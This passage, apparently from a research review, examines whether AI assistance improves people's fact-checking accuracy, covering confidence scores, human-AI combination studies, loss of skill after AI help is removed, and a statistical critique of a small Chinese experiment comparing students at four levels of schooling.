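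| Score for each argument | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, but they changed people's behaviour. Highlighting uncertain words was meant to point out possible errors, but it made people agree with the model more often. People who saw the diagram of arguments clicked on links about 40% less often than the comparison group and searched the web less, even though they were less confident in their final answers. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised all the important information.

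The confidence scores probably didn't help because they were poor. Language models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left this uncorrected to reflect the current state of the technology. A score can help people find errors only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating GPT-4o's estimates against the reference answers, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

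The comparison groups also differed. Agarwal and colleagues' 3.5-point gain came from showing people a probability rather than giving them no AI help. Villavicencio and colleagues measured what a score adds when people already have the model's answer. Their results and the DeepMind results suggest that it adds little. However, the medical experiment had 48 people per group, so it could have missed a gain of a few points. All its participants had at least an undergraduate degree, so it cannot show whether people with less schooling would respond differently.

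### When people and AI do better together

Fact-checking fits the wider pattern, in which people with AI do better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two. In the 2024 review *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments, the result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The review illustrates this with two tasks from a single study:

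| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks. The reviewers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Fact-checking with a current model is more like the hotel-review task, since the model is usually more accurate than the person. The DeepMind team avoided this problem by selecting a set of sentences on which people were more accurate.

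In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results with some division of labour, both relative to people alone and relative to the better of people alone or AI alone. This agrees with the fact-checking results, but it compares different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

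The two reviews disagree about explanations. The 2024 review found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, but the update found that people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. One reason may be that the effect of an explanation depends on how often the model is right. The update covers only generative AI, while the earlier review covered mostly older kinds of systems.

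### When the model's doubts do not identify the right cases

Giving people the cases where the model has low confidence helps only if they do better than the model on those cases. Xu and colleagues tested this on a wider range of tasks, including factual questions, long documents and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people's majority answers scored 49.9%. Sending selected questions to people raised the combined score to only 69.3%.

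The 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance, and the researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it was real. Sending people exactly the 8.9% of questions that they got right and the model got wrong would have raised total accuracy to nearly 78%. But the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

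People also had no advantage over the model on doubtful cases, unlike in the DeepMind experiment. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it scored 37.7% and unaided people scored 28.4%. These questions were hard for people too, so giving them to people rarely improved accuracy.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy on the doubtful questions rose to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

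Breaking questions into smaller parts and giving people only the parts on which the model had low confidence raised accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It did not help on the deception tasks, because the model's smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but never whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

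Results on the search questions give some reason to expect that people can contribute to fact-checking. People did well on questions that a single search could answer, while the model was better at combining several pieces of information. A system that sent people the simple lookups the model had failed might use their help better than one that relied only on the model's confidence.

### Whether feedback would change the result

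Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers included in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they worked.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, although that estimate is very uncertain and the true effect could be zero or negative. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience which ones to believe.

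Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Their participants saw only a probability, with no explanation, and learned the correct answer after every statement, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. The case for combining feedback with explanations is tentative because none of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed assigned feedback at random.

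## Repeated use, and accuracy after the help is removed

In most experiments so far, people could see the model's help while they answered. Someone who consults a chatbot every week might pick up its methods and get better at judging claims alone, or might stop practising and get worse. To find out, researchers have to take the help away and test people on new claims.

### A month of sessions with a chatbot

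*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study of 67 people from the United States and Britain, with 40-minute sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Participants judged whether pairs of news images and headlines were real or AI-generated, including a fake that showed violent clashes in San Francisco over a ban on same-sex marriage.

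In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged four new items alone. Half the items were fake. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with Google Search and had instructions to persuade people who had answered wrongly and to reinforce correct answers.

The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time, and people who started with the right one kept it 99% of the time. But accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all of the drop was on fake items, where accuracy trended down by about 26 points over the month. The downward trend on real items was 3 points and not significant.

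The university's own article, MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, presents this as a loss of skill and compares it to the effect of GPS on people's sense of direction. The 15-point fall is measured from the new items in week 0, which people judged after their first conversation with the chatbot, and not from "before the study started", as the article says.

The items people judged at the start of each session are closer to the comparison the article describes. Accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. This is weak evidence of a decline and does not suggest that people had learned to spot fakes.

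### Other explanations for the fall

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so participants might have done worse by the third session anyway. Participants' pay did not depend on accuracy, and the task may have become tedious. The researchers also spread only 49 items over the three sessions, so the later items may have been harder.

Fatigue could also have contributed, since the new items came last, after conversations that averaged nine turns on each of four items. Tired people may look less closely at pictures, which would mainly affect their accuracy on fakes. But participants would have been tired in week 0 too, so fatigue can explain the fall only if it got worse from one session to the next.

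Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, because accuracy fell less at the start of sessions than at the end. But the two falls differ by only 8.5 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard error of that difference at about 6 points. Each person judged only two new fakes per session, or about 134 judgments across the whole group, so the data can't show whether people recovered.

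The study also cannot measure over-reliance on the chatbot's errors, because the researchers tested the system on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong. The measured rate at which participants expressed agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the course of the study. Rani and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance, but it is also reasonable to agree more with a source that keeps being right.

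They also suggest that chatbots should ask guiding questions instead of giving answers, which MIT News describes as being a coach rather than a crutch. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did better on new fakes afterwards, but the correlation was only just significant (p = .047), and the researchers had looked for 21 kinds of conversational move. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy before the conversations, so the chatbot may have asked more of them of people who were already good at the task.

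### A comparison with people who had no AI help

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) included the kind of comparison group that the month-long study lacked. It tested an assistant, also called Althea, that looks up a claim's source, existing fact checks, other evidence and opposing views. The researchers randomly assigned 640 US adults to three groups. One group got a summary that opened with the assistant's verdict and named its sources. Another chose what evidence to look up, and the assistant prompted them for their view after each step. The third read unrelated news.

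The team later recruited another 321 people to check claims with the websites and tools they normally used. All participants labelled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. About ten days later, 601 of the 961 returned and judged claims without Althea.

| First session | Accuracy at once | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
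| Althea's summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploring with Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |

In a single session, both versions of Althea initially raised accuracy by about 25 points. Ten days later, roughly a third of that advantage remained on the claims people had already checked. None of it carried over to new claims, so the session did not make people better fact-checkers.

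Althea did not make people much less accurate on new claims either. Both Althea groups scored within 3 points of the people who had read unrelated news. The standard error of each difference is about 4 points, so a loss of up to about 10 points is possible, but one of 15 is unlikely. This is better evidence about whether assistance erodes skill than the month-long study provides, because the researchers assigned these three groups at random. But it covers only one session, and harm could build up with regular use.

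Accuracy can also drop between sessions without any AI involvement, which is why a comparison group matters. The group that read unrelated news never used Althea, yet their accuracy on the same claims fell by about 9 points in ten days. Repetition may be part of the reason, since people tend to find a claim more believable when they see it again. Repetition would not explain the fall in Rani and colleagues' study, where the items were new.

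Althea's exploratory version was meant to make people do more of the reasoning themselves, but it worked no better than the summary. The exploratory version still included professional fact-checkers' ratings and Althea's own interpretation, so the experiment does not show what people would learn from an assistant that only asked questions or supplied evidence.

### How much the people who searched had learned

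The people who had done their own checking were 16 to 18 points more accurate on new claims than the other groups. Churina and colleagues conclude that practising without an AI system is more likely to produce lasting improvement.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because the researchers recruited this group separately and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session and those who did not had scored 71.0%, but the difference was not significant. To erase the group's advantage, the people who dropped out would have had to average as low as 43% to 48% on the new claims. In a stricter test, the researchers removed enough of the group's top scorers to offset its lower return rate. The rest still scored 63% to 67%, but their lead was no longer significant.

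Another possible explanation is that the people who returned were still searching the web. They were as accurate on new claims "without any tool" as they had been when they could search the whole web, but the follow-up was an online survey and the researchers did not log this group's web use. A lasting habit of looking things up would be valuable, but it is different from judging claims better unaided. The original instructions also allowed any tool, so some people in this group may have used chatbots.

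### Lost skill and missed practice

A chatbot could leave people less able to work alone by weakening a skill they already have, or by replacing practice that would have improved it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied this in randomised experiments on fractions and reading comprehension, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. The tasks did not involve fact-checking, but every experiment included a group that worked without AI.

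In the larger fractions experiment, 585 people who had passed a short pretest and an attention check worked through 11 problems. About half of them had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. The group that had started with GPT-5 solved 71% of these, and the group that had worked alone solved 77%.

An earlier experiment found a much larger gap, 57% compared with 74%, but its exclusion rule probably inflated the difference. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were poor at fractions could reach three by copying GPT-5's answers.

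People's later accuracy without GPT-5 seemed to depend on how they had used it. In the larger experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and those who had access but did not use it solved 89%. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the tool, so differences in motivation could explain some of the gap. People who had asked for answers also skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the group without AI, possibly because they had become less willing to try.

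The people without AI had solved 11 problems themselves and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so part of the 6-point gap may be due to practice that the other group missed. Althea's users, by contrast, did about as well on new claims as people who had read unrelated news and so had not practised either. They did much worse than people who had done their own checking, although that comparison was not randomised.

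Both experiments are consistent with the idea that people who let an AI do the work miss a chance to improve. There is less evidence that using AI to check facts weakens people's existing skill. The results of the month-long study could reflect such a loss, but the study had no comparison group to rule out boredom or harder items as the cause.

### Help for people who have already improved

The Google DeepMind experiments show how the value of help changes as people get better at the task. For a third wave, Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then practised on earlier waves and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave.

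Unaided accuracy rose even though many people in the pool had practised with AI help in the second wave. This counts against the view that using AI inevitably erodes the skill, but the researchers did not compare people who had practised with help to those who had practised without it. Better raters may also have been more likely to stay in the pool.

On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, quoted evidence no longer raised accuracy significantly. Showing the evidence with the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display without the confidence score made no significant difference.

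The second wave helps explain the drop. Less practised raters had scored 67.3% alone on these sentences and about 69% with the full display, which gave a complete argument and a verdict. Practice therefore raised unaided accuracy by about 7 points but accuracy with the display by only about 1. Practised raters seem to have followed the model's mistakes on sentences they could have judged correctly themselves.

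If everyone using the display on these sentences scored about 69%, regardless of skill, a person who scores 60% alone would gain 9 points, while someone who scores 80% alone would lose 11. Skilled users could therefore lose more accuracy from a persuasive but unreliable assistant, unless their skill also helps them catch its mistakes.

Across the full set of sentences, practised raters were still more accurate with AI help than without it, so skilled people need not avoid it altogether. The help reduced their accuracy only on sentences that were difficult for the model. On those, a skilled person may do better to reach a view before reading the model's verdict, but this requires a confidence score good enough to identify them.

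## The experiment across four levels of schooling

The DeepMind raters gained less from the model's help once they had practised checking facts. Schooling might also reduce the gain, because people who already judge most claims correctly have less room to improve. Or it might increase it, if education helps people notice when a model is wrong. Guo and colleagues are among the very few researchers to have tested the effect of schooling directly, in a small experiment that accompanies CANDY, their dataset of Chinese news items.

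The participants were 48 students, 12 each from elementary school, middle school, undergraduate programs and master's programs. At each level, three students worked alone, three used the Chinese search engine Baidu, three used GPT-4o, and three used GPT-4o with web search. Each student received $50.

Each participant judged 140 claims as true or as rumours, with 20 claims on each of seven subjects, such as health, politics and disasters. Half the claims dated from before November 2023, which Guo and colleagues give as GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off, and half from after. One false claim in the dataset is that volcanic activity on the Moon stopped 3 billion years ago, when it continued until about 2 billion years ago.

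| Claims | Who judged | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Students alone | 58.3 | 65.7 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| Older | Students with Baidu | 68.7 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| Older | Students with GPT-4o | 79.3 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Older | Students with GPT-4o and web retrieval | 81.0 | 82.7 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| Older | GPT-4o alone | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
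| Newer | Students alone | 61.7 | 66.3 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Newer | Students with Baidu | 72.3 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Newer | Students with GPT-4o | 74.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Newer | Students with GPT-4o and web retrieval | 76.7 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Newer | GPT-4o alone | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

(All figures are percentages of correct answers. GPT-4o's own score involves no student, so it is the same in every column.)

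The gain from each kind of help is the score with that help minus the unaided score, in percentage points. The last column is the elementary pupils' gain minus the master's students' gain, which is the education interaction between the lowest and highest levels.

| Claims | Help | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's | Elementary minus master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
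| Older | Baidu | 10.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | −2.3 |
| Older | GPT-4o | 21.0 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 12.0 | +9.0 |
| Older | GPT-4o and web retrieval | 22.7 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 14.7 | +8.0 |
| Newer | Baidu | 10.6 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 9.3 | +1.3 |
| Newer | GPT-4o | 12.6 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | +2.6 |
| Newer | GPT-4o and web retrieval | 15.0 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 14.0 | +1.0 |

On older claims, GPT-4o helped the youngest pupils most, and the benefit shrank with each level of schooling. The pattern was much weaker on newer claims. Master's students were 11.0 points more accurate than elementary pupils when both groups worked alone, and still 10.0 points more accurate with web retrieval.

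### How the published conclusions compare with the results

Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "significantly improves" accuracy at every level. They report no significance test, but the average benefit is large enough to pass a rough one. Across the four levels, GPT-4o added an average of 15.6 points on older claims and 10.1 on newer ones. Each average comes from comparing 12 students with 12 others and has a standard error of about 4 points, even if students at the same level differ considerably in skill. The evidence for any single level is much weaker because it compares only three students with three others.

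They also write that students with GPT-4o consistently outperformed students with Baidu, but this is wrong in two of the eight comparisons. Master's students did slightly better with Baidu on older claims (85.7% against 85.0%), and so did undergraduates on newer claims (79.7% against 78.7%). On average, GPT-4o was 4.5 points ahead of Baidu on older claims and less than 1 point ahead on newer ones. The British trial also found little difference between chatbots and search engines.

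Guo and colleagues suggest that a chatbot gives clearer guidance than scattered web pages. They didn't test this, but it would help explain why GPT-4o beat Baidu by 10.6 points among elementary pupils on older claims but not among master's students. Using a search engine well takes more reading and judgement than getting an answer from a chatbot.

GPT-4o with web retrieval gave the best results in all eight comparisons, as they state. Compared with GPT-4o alone as a helper, retrieval added 1.8 points on older claims and 3.6 on newer ones. The gain on newer claims, which GPT-4o could not have seen in training, may not have been larger because claims were dated by publication. A health tip or a fact about the Moon published in 2024 may concern something that people have known for decades.

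The paper's introduction also claims that help made students more efficient, but the paper reports no times. Timing matters because, at the pace of Si and colleagues' participants, checking 140 claims would take about two and a half hours with ready-made explanations and about six hours with passages to read. Students with Baidu may have checked claims less carefully to save time, and the youngest pupils may have tired long before the end.

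### Students with GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o alone

All eight groups that used GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone, whereas in most fact-checking experiments so far, people with a model's help were less accurate than the model. The youngest pupils outscored GPT-4o by only 1.3 points on older claims and 3.3 on newer ones, so they could have scored almost as well by copying its answers. Master's students outscored it by 7.0 and 11.7 points.

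The master's students' result on newer claims is hard to explain by good judgement alone. They scored 72.7% without help, GPT-4o scored 71%, and with its help they scored 82.7%. If the students and GPT-4o made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 40% of claims, and to reach 82.7% the students would have to choose the right answer in 77% of those cases. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time. At that rate, the master's students would have reached about 79%, even if they never gave up a correct answer.

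One possible explanation is that the students got better answers out of GPT-4o than the researchers did. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had invented supporting facts. When they reworded each claim to say the event had not happened, 93% of the replies still contained invented facts. When they turned the claims into questions, only 14% did. The standard test gave GPT-4o a statement and asked for a verdict, but someone chatting with it would naturally ask a question, and could ask another if the reply looked odd.

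The score for GPT-4o alone may also be unusually low. GPT-4o averaged 86% on the older claims in the full dataset and 78% on the 70 claims in the experiment. Those 70 may have been harder by chance, since a sample of that size has a standard error of about 5 points. But if 78% understates how often GPT-4o gave the students a correct answer, the students may not have improved on its answers. And the three master's students with GPT-4o may have been better at the task than the three who worked alone.

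Students who used GPT-4o with web retrieval had the highest scores in the experiment. Guo and colleagues did not report how accurate the model was on its own, however, so the results don't show whether these students were more accurate than the model alone.

On older claims, GPT-4o alone was more accurate than unaided students at every level, and on newer claims it was only 1 or 2 points behind the undergraduates and master's students. These results are less clear-cut than the paper's description of GPT-4o as too unreliable to check facts by itself and more useful as an assistant.

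### Whether Baidu was a fair comparison

A more recent study, *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested nine search engines and AI systems on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search logs. For the search engines, it simulated a hurried user who reads down the first ten results and accepts the first one that clearly answers yes or no. On Baidu, this user found an answer to 95.5% of the questions and a correct answer to 71.8%.

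Accuracy was much lower than average when the correct answer was no. On the three search engines in the study, the hurried user got only 32% to 45% of these questions right, compared with more than 88% when the correct answer was yes. A more careful user, who took the majority view of the first three clear answers, did no better on the "no" questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because web pages more often support a statement than contradict it. Their method may also explain some of the low accuracy. AI models both worked out the reference answers and read the search results, and their readings matched human judgements for only 80% of a sample.

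About half the claims in CANDY are false. If the same is true of the 140 in the experiment, the hurried user would score between 60% and 70%. The students with Baidu did better, scoring from 68.7% for elementary pupils to 85.7% for master's students. Both figures are for older claims. The students could use their own knowledge as well as what they read, and their instructions told them to expect rumours.

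The students may also have had an easier search because many of the claims came from official rumour-refutation sites. A student who typed in a false claim might find the page that supplied the reference answer, and GPT-4o with web retrieval could benefit in the same way. Both would probably do worse on a rumour that nobody has refuted yet, and Aslett and colleagues' experiments with fresh news stories suggest that searching could even be misleading.

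Other features of the dataset could have favoured GPT-4o over Baidu. GPT-4o drafted the labels from the official articles, and people then checked them. Any mistakes they missed would count in favour of students who followed GPT-4o. The researchers also made some claims by altering real ones. One claim applied the legal limit for a contaminant in pickled vegetables to toona, a tree with edible leaves. A search for such a claim won't find a refutation. The paper doesn't report how many of the 140 claims were altered.

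The students who used Baidu may also have had AI help. The newest claims in the dataset date from October 2024 and the paper appeared in September 2025, so the experiment probably took place between those dates. According to Yicai Global's *Baidu Drops Despite 42% Jump in First-Quarter Profit on AI, Robotaxis*, AI-generated content made up 35% of Baidu's mobile search results in April 2025, up from 22% in January. If the students saw some of it, the experiment partly compared one AI system with another.

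Baidu has changed further since then; Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post* in July 2025 that it was making its biggest search changes in a decade. Liu and colleagues collected their results in early 2026, so their figures are only a rough guide to what the students saw.

### Whether the youngest pupils made better use of GPT-4o

Elementary pupils gained 21 points, but they started at 58.3%, not far above guessing, so the gain does not show that they used GPT-4o more skilfully than older students. If every student had copied GPT-4o on the older claims, elementary pupils would have gained 19.7 points and master's students 5.0, a difference of 14.7. The actual difference was smaller, at 9.0 points, because master's students gained more than they would have by copying.

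The share of errors that the help removed takes account of where each group started.

| Claims | Help | Elementary school | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Baidu | 25% | 47% |
| Older | GPT-4o | 50% | 44% |
| Older | GPT-4o and web retrieval | 54% | 54% |
| Newer | Baidu | 28% | 34% |
| Newer | GPT-4o | 33% | 37% |
| Newer | GPT-4o and web retrieval | 39% | 51% |

Elementary pupils removed a larger share of their errors than master's students only with GPT-4o on older claims, and by a small margin. Master's students removed a larger share in four of the other five comparisons. The difference was largest with Baidu on older claims, where master's students removed almost half of their errors and elementary pupils removed a quarter.

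GPT-4o shrank the gap in accuracy between the lowest and highest levels of schooling from 14.7 points to 5.7 on older claims, mostly by bringing everyone close to the same score. This effect depends on the model being accurate. On newer claims, where GPT-4o was less accurate, the gap shrank only from 11.0 points to 8.4.

### How uncertain the difference is

With three students in each group, even a 9-point difference could be due to chance. Each group made 3 × 70 = 210 judgements on the older claims. If every judgement were independent, a group with accuracy *p* would have a standard error of

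√(*p*(1 − *p*) / 210).

This is 3.4 points for elementary pupils alone, 2.8 for those with GPT-4o, 3.1 for master's students alone and 2.5 for those with GPT-4o. The difference between the two gains involves all four groups, so its standard error is

√(3.4² + 2.8² + 3.1² + 2.5²) ≈ 5.9 points.

The 95% interval around the 9-point difference would then run from about −3 to 21.

That calculation treats the three students in a group as equally skilled. But students differ in skill, so 70 answers from one student are less informative than 70 answers from 70 students. Suppose skill within each group has a standard deviation of 8 points. This adds 8²/3, or about 21, to each of the four squared terms, and the standard error rises to about 11 points. The interval then runs from −12 to 30, so the results are compatible with elementary pupils gaining far more than master's students, the same amount,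 or considerably less.

Guo and colleagues do not report individual scores, so the 8 points is an assumption. A misinformation test from the University of Cambridge suggests it could be too low. In an April 2023 survey of US adults, 11% of those aged 18 to 29 judged more than 16 of 20 headlines correctly, and 36% judged 10 or fewer correctly. After allowing for luck on such a short test, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that much variation, the standard error in CANDY would be about 18. But students at the same level of schooling probably vary less than young Americans in general.

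The results suggest a smaller spread. Accuracy rises from one level of schooling to the next at all 24 steps in the main table. With a standard deviation of 8 points, accuracy should have fallen by chance at about eight of those steps, and at several even if everyone in a group had been equally skilled. The paper does not explain why the rise is so consistent or describe how the researchers recruited the students. If they chose similar people, such as classmates, the standard error of 6 points would be closer to the truth, but the results would then describe a few classes better than they describe levels of schooling.

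Using all four levels instead of the two extremes does not help much. On older claims, the gain from GPT-4o falls by about 3.0 points per level, with a standard error of 1.9 or 3.5 depending on the same assumption about skill. The similar result for GPT-4o with web retrieval is not independent confirmation, because both gains are measured against the same unaided students. If the three elementary pupils who worked alone happened to be weak, both gains at that level would look too large.

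The 9.0-point difference is also the largest of the six in the last column of the gains table, which average 3.3 points. Picking out the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the effect.

### How many students the experiment needed

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a true difference of 9 points, the standard error would have to be about 3.2 points. If skill has a standard deviation of 8 points, that requires about 35 students in each group. The four groups in this one comparison would then need 140 students, and the whole experiment would need 560. If all the students in a group were equally skilled, ten per group would be enough. Detecting a true difference half as large would require four times as many students.

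With three per group and the same 8-point spread, the chance of detecting a true 9-point difference was about 13%. The measured difference would have had to be at least 21 points to count as significant, more than twice the true one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns of this kind of exaggeration in research on language technology. Most of the human evaluations it examined used too few people or too few items.

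Estimating the difference between two groups' gains as precisely as their average gain takes about four times as many people, and the difference is usually smaller than the average. If it is half as large, detecting it takes 16 times as many people, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. In CANDY, elementary pupils and master's students gained an average of 16.5 points from GPT-4o on older claims, and their gains differed by 9.0 points. Establishing that difference as firmly as the average gain would take about 13 times as many students.

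Guo and colleagues could have measured the gain from GPT-4o more precisely with the same number of people. If six students at each level had judged half of the older claims alone and the other half with GPT-4o, each student's skill would have affected both scores and mostly cancelled out when one was subtracted from the other. The standard error of the gain would have been about 6 points instead of 11, provided that GPT-4o helped students at the same level about equally.

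### Level of schooling is also age

Even a much larger version of this experiment would not isolate the effect of education. The participants were all students, so those at lower levels of schooling were also younger. Chinese children usually attend elementary school from about age 6 to 12, while most master's students are in their twenties. A master's student has had more schooling than a ten-year-old, but also more years of reading news, using the internet and learning which sources to trust. No statistical adjustment can separate these influences when schooling and age rise together for everyone in the sample.

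The results are therefore weak evidence about adults who left school early. A 50-year-old with only an elementary education may know far more than a child about health, money and local affairs, but may find a chatbot harder to use. Such adults could gain either more or less from GPT-4o than the pupils did, and CANDY included none of them.

The master's students also differ from the other groups because universities chose them partly for ability. They might have been better fact-checkers than their classmates even as children.

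Undergraduates and master's students, the two groups closest in age, showed no clear difference in how much they benefited from GPT-4o. Undergraduates gained 1 point more than master's students on older claims and 3.6 points less on newer ones, and both differences are well within the margin of error. But both groups are highly educated, so comparing them says little about the effect of schooling. A better test would compare adults of similar age who finished their education at different levels.

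## Education and age in other studies

In the Chinese experiment, elementary pupils gained more from GPT-4o than master's students did on older claims. But each group had only three students, and the pupils were much younger as well as less educated. Larger studies have measured how well people of different education and age judge news without help, which indicates how much room each group has to improve. Some trials of model assistance also recorded participants' education and age, but did not necessarily test whether either one mattered.

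### How education could change the benefit

People with less schooling may start from lower accuracy and so have more room to improve. Suppose people copy the model's verdict on a fixed share *f* of claims, without regard to whether it is right, and judge the rest themselves. If the model's accuracy is *q* and their unaided accuracy is *u*, their gain is

*f*(*q* − *u*),

which is larger when *u* is lower. Take two groups that score 55% and 75% alone and copy the model on half the claims. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they score 72.5% and 82.5%, so the gap between them halves from 20 points to 10. With a model that is right only 60% of the time, they score 57.5% and 67.5%. The gap halves again, but mainly because the better-educated group has lost 7.5 points. A narrower gap is therefore not always good news.

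Education may also help people use the tool. They might ask clearer questions, choose better search terms or notice that a source is weak. Each group would then have its own *q*. If the less-educated group gets right answers from the tool 70% of the time and the better-educated group 90% of the time, both gain 7.5 points and the gap stays at 20. Help widens the gap only if the groups differ more in the quality of the answers they get than they did in their original accuracy. The difference in answer quality should be largest with search engines and live chatbots, and smaller when everyone reads the same prepared explanation. Aslett and colleagues' work on fresh news stories offers some support for this, because people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in a false headline and get unreliable results.

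Finally, the groups may differ in how readily they reject the model's wrong answers. Suppose that when the model is wrong, better-educated people are still right 45% of the time and less-educated people 25% of the time. This adds 8 points to the gap in assisted accuracy if the model is right on 60% of claims, but only 2 points if it is right on 90%. People who question the model more may also reject more of its correct verdicts. If that makes the better-educated group 5 points less accurate than the less-educated group when the model is right, they will be more accurate overall only if the model is right on less than 80% of claims.

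These effects can cancel out, so equal gains across education levels would not prove that education is irrelevant. To separate the effects, researchers would have to report each group's accuracy separately for cases where the model's verdict was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Unaided judgement among adults

Among American adults judging news headlines without help, people with less education are barely less accurate than those with more. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the original data from 31 US studies, in which 11,561 adults made 256,337 judgements of true and false headlines. They used only the control groups from studies that tested some kind of help. Participants were right about 68% of the time, with little difference between true and false headlines.

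The team's statistical model estimates people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from any general tendency to answer "true" or "false". The table converts the estimates into approximate percentage points of accuracy. Each row compares people one standard deviation above the average on a trait with people one standard deviation below it, holding the other traits equal.

| Trait | True headlines | False headlines | Equal mix |
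|---|---|---|---|
| More education | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Older | 0 | +11 | +6 |
| More analytical | +4 | +16 | +10 |

Sultan and colleagues predicted before the analysis that education would improve people's ability to tell true from false, but concluded that it did not. Their 95% interval corresponds to a gain of 0 to 2 points. Better-educated people leaned slightly towards answering "true", so they would have scored a little lower than others in a study that showed only false headlines.

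If unaided accuracy differs by only about 1 point between education levels, then differences in room to improve can explain at most about a 1-point difference in how much people benefit from an accurate model. Any larger difference in benefit on this kind of headline would have to come from how people use the tool or respond to its mistakes.

The researchers see their result as a reason to worry about what schools and universities teach. But their statistical model may understate the effect of education because it holds analytical thinking constant. If schooling improves people's judgement by making them more analytical, the estimate for education excludes that improvement.

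The data also provide limited evidence about people with very little schooling, because the lowest of the team's three education levels combined people who had left secondary school early with people who had finished it. Four of the 31 studies had no education data, so the team gave participants in those studies the average value.

Age made a clearer difference than education. Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they also leaned towards answering "false". On true headlines these two effects cancelled out, so their advantage was almost entirely on false ones. An accurate model would therefore help younger adults most, particularly on false headlines.

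Older people who join online studies may have better digital skills than others their age, as Sultan and colleagues point out. Accuracy can also depend on where participants are recruited. Those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were roughly 9 points more accurate than those from the survey company Lucid, a far larger difference than the one associated with education.

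### Adolescents

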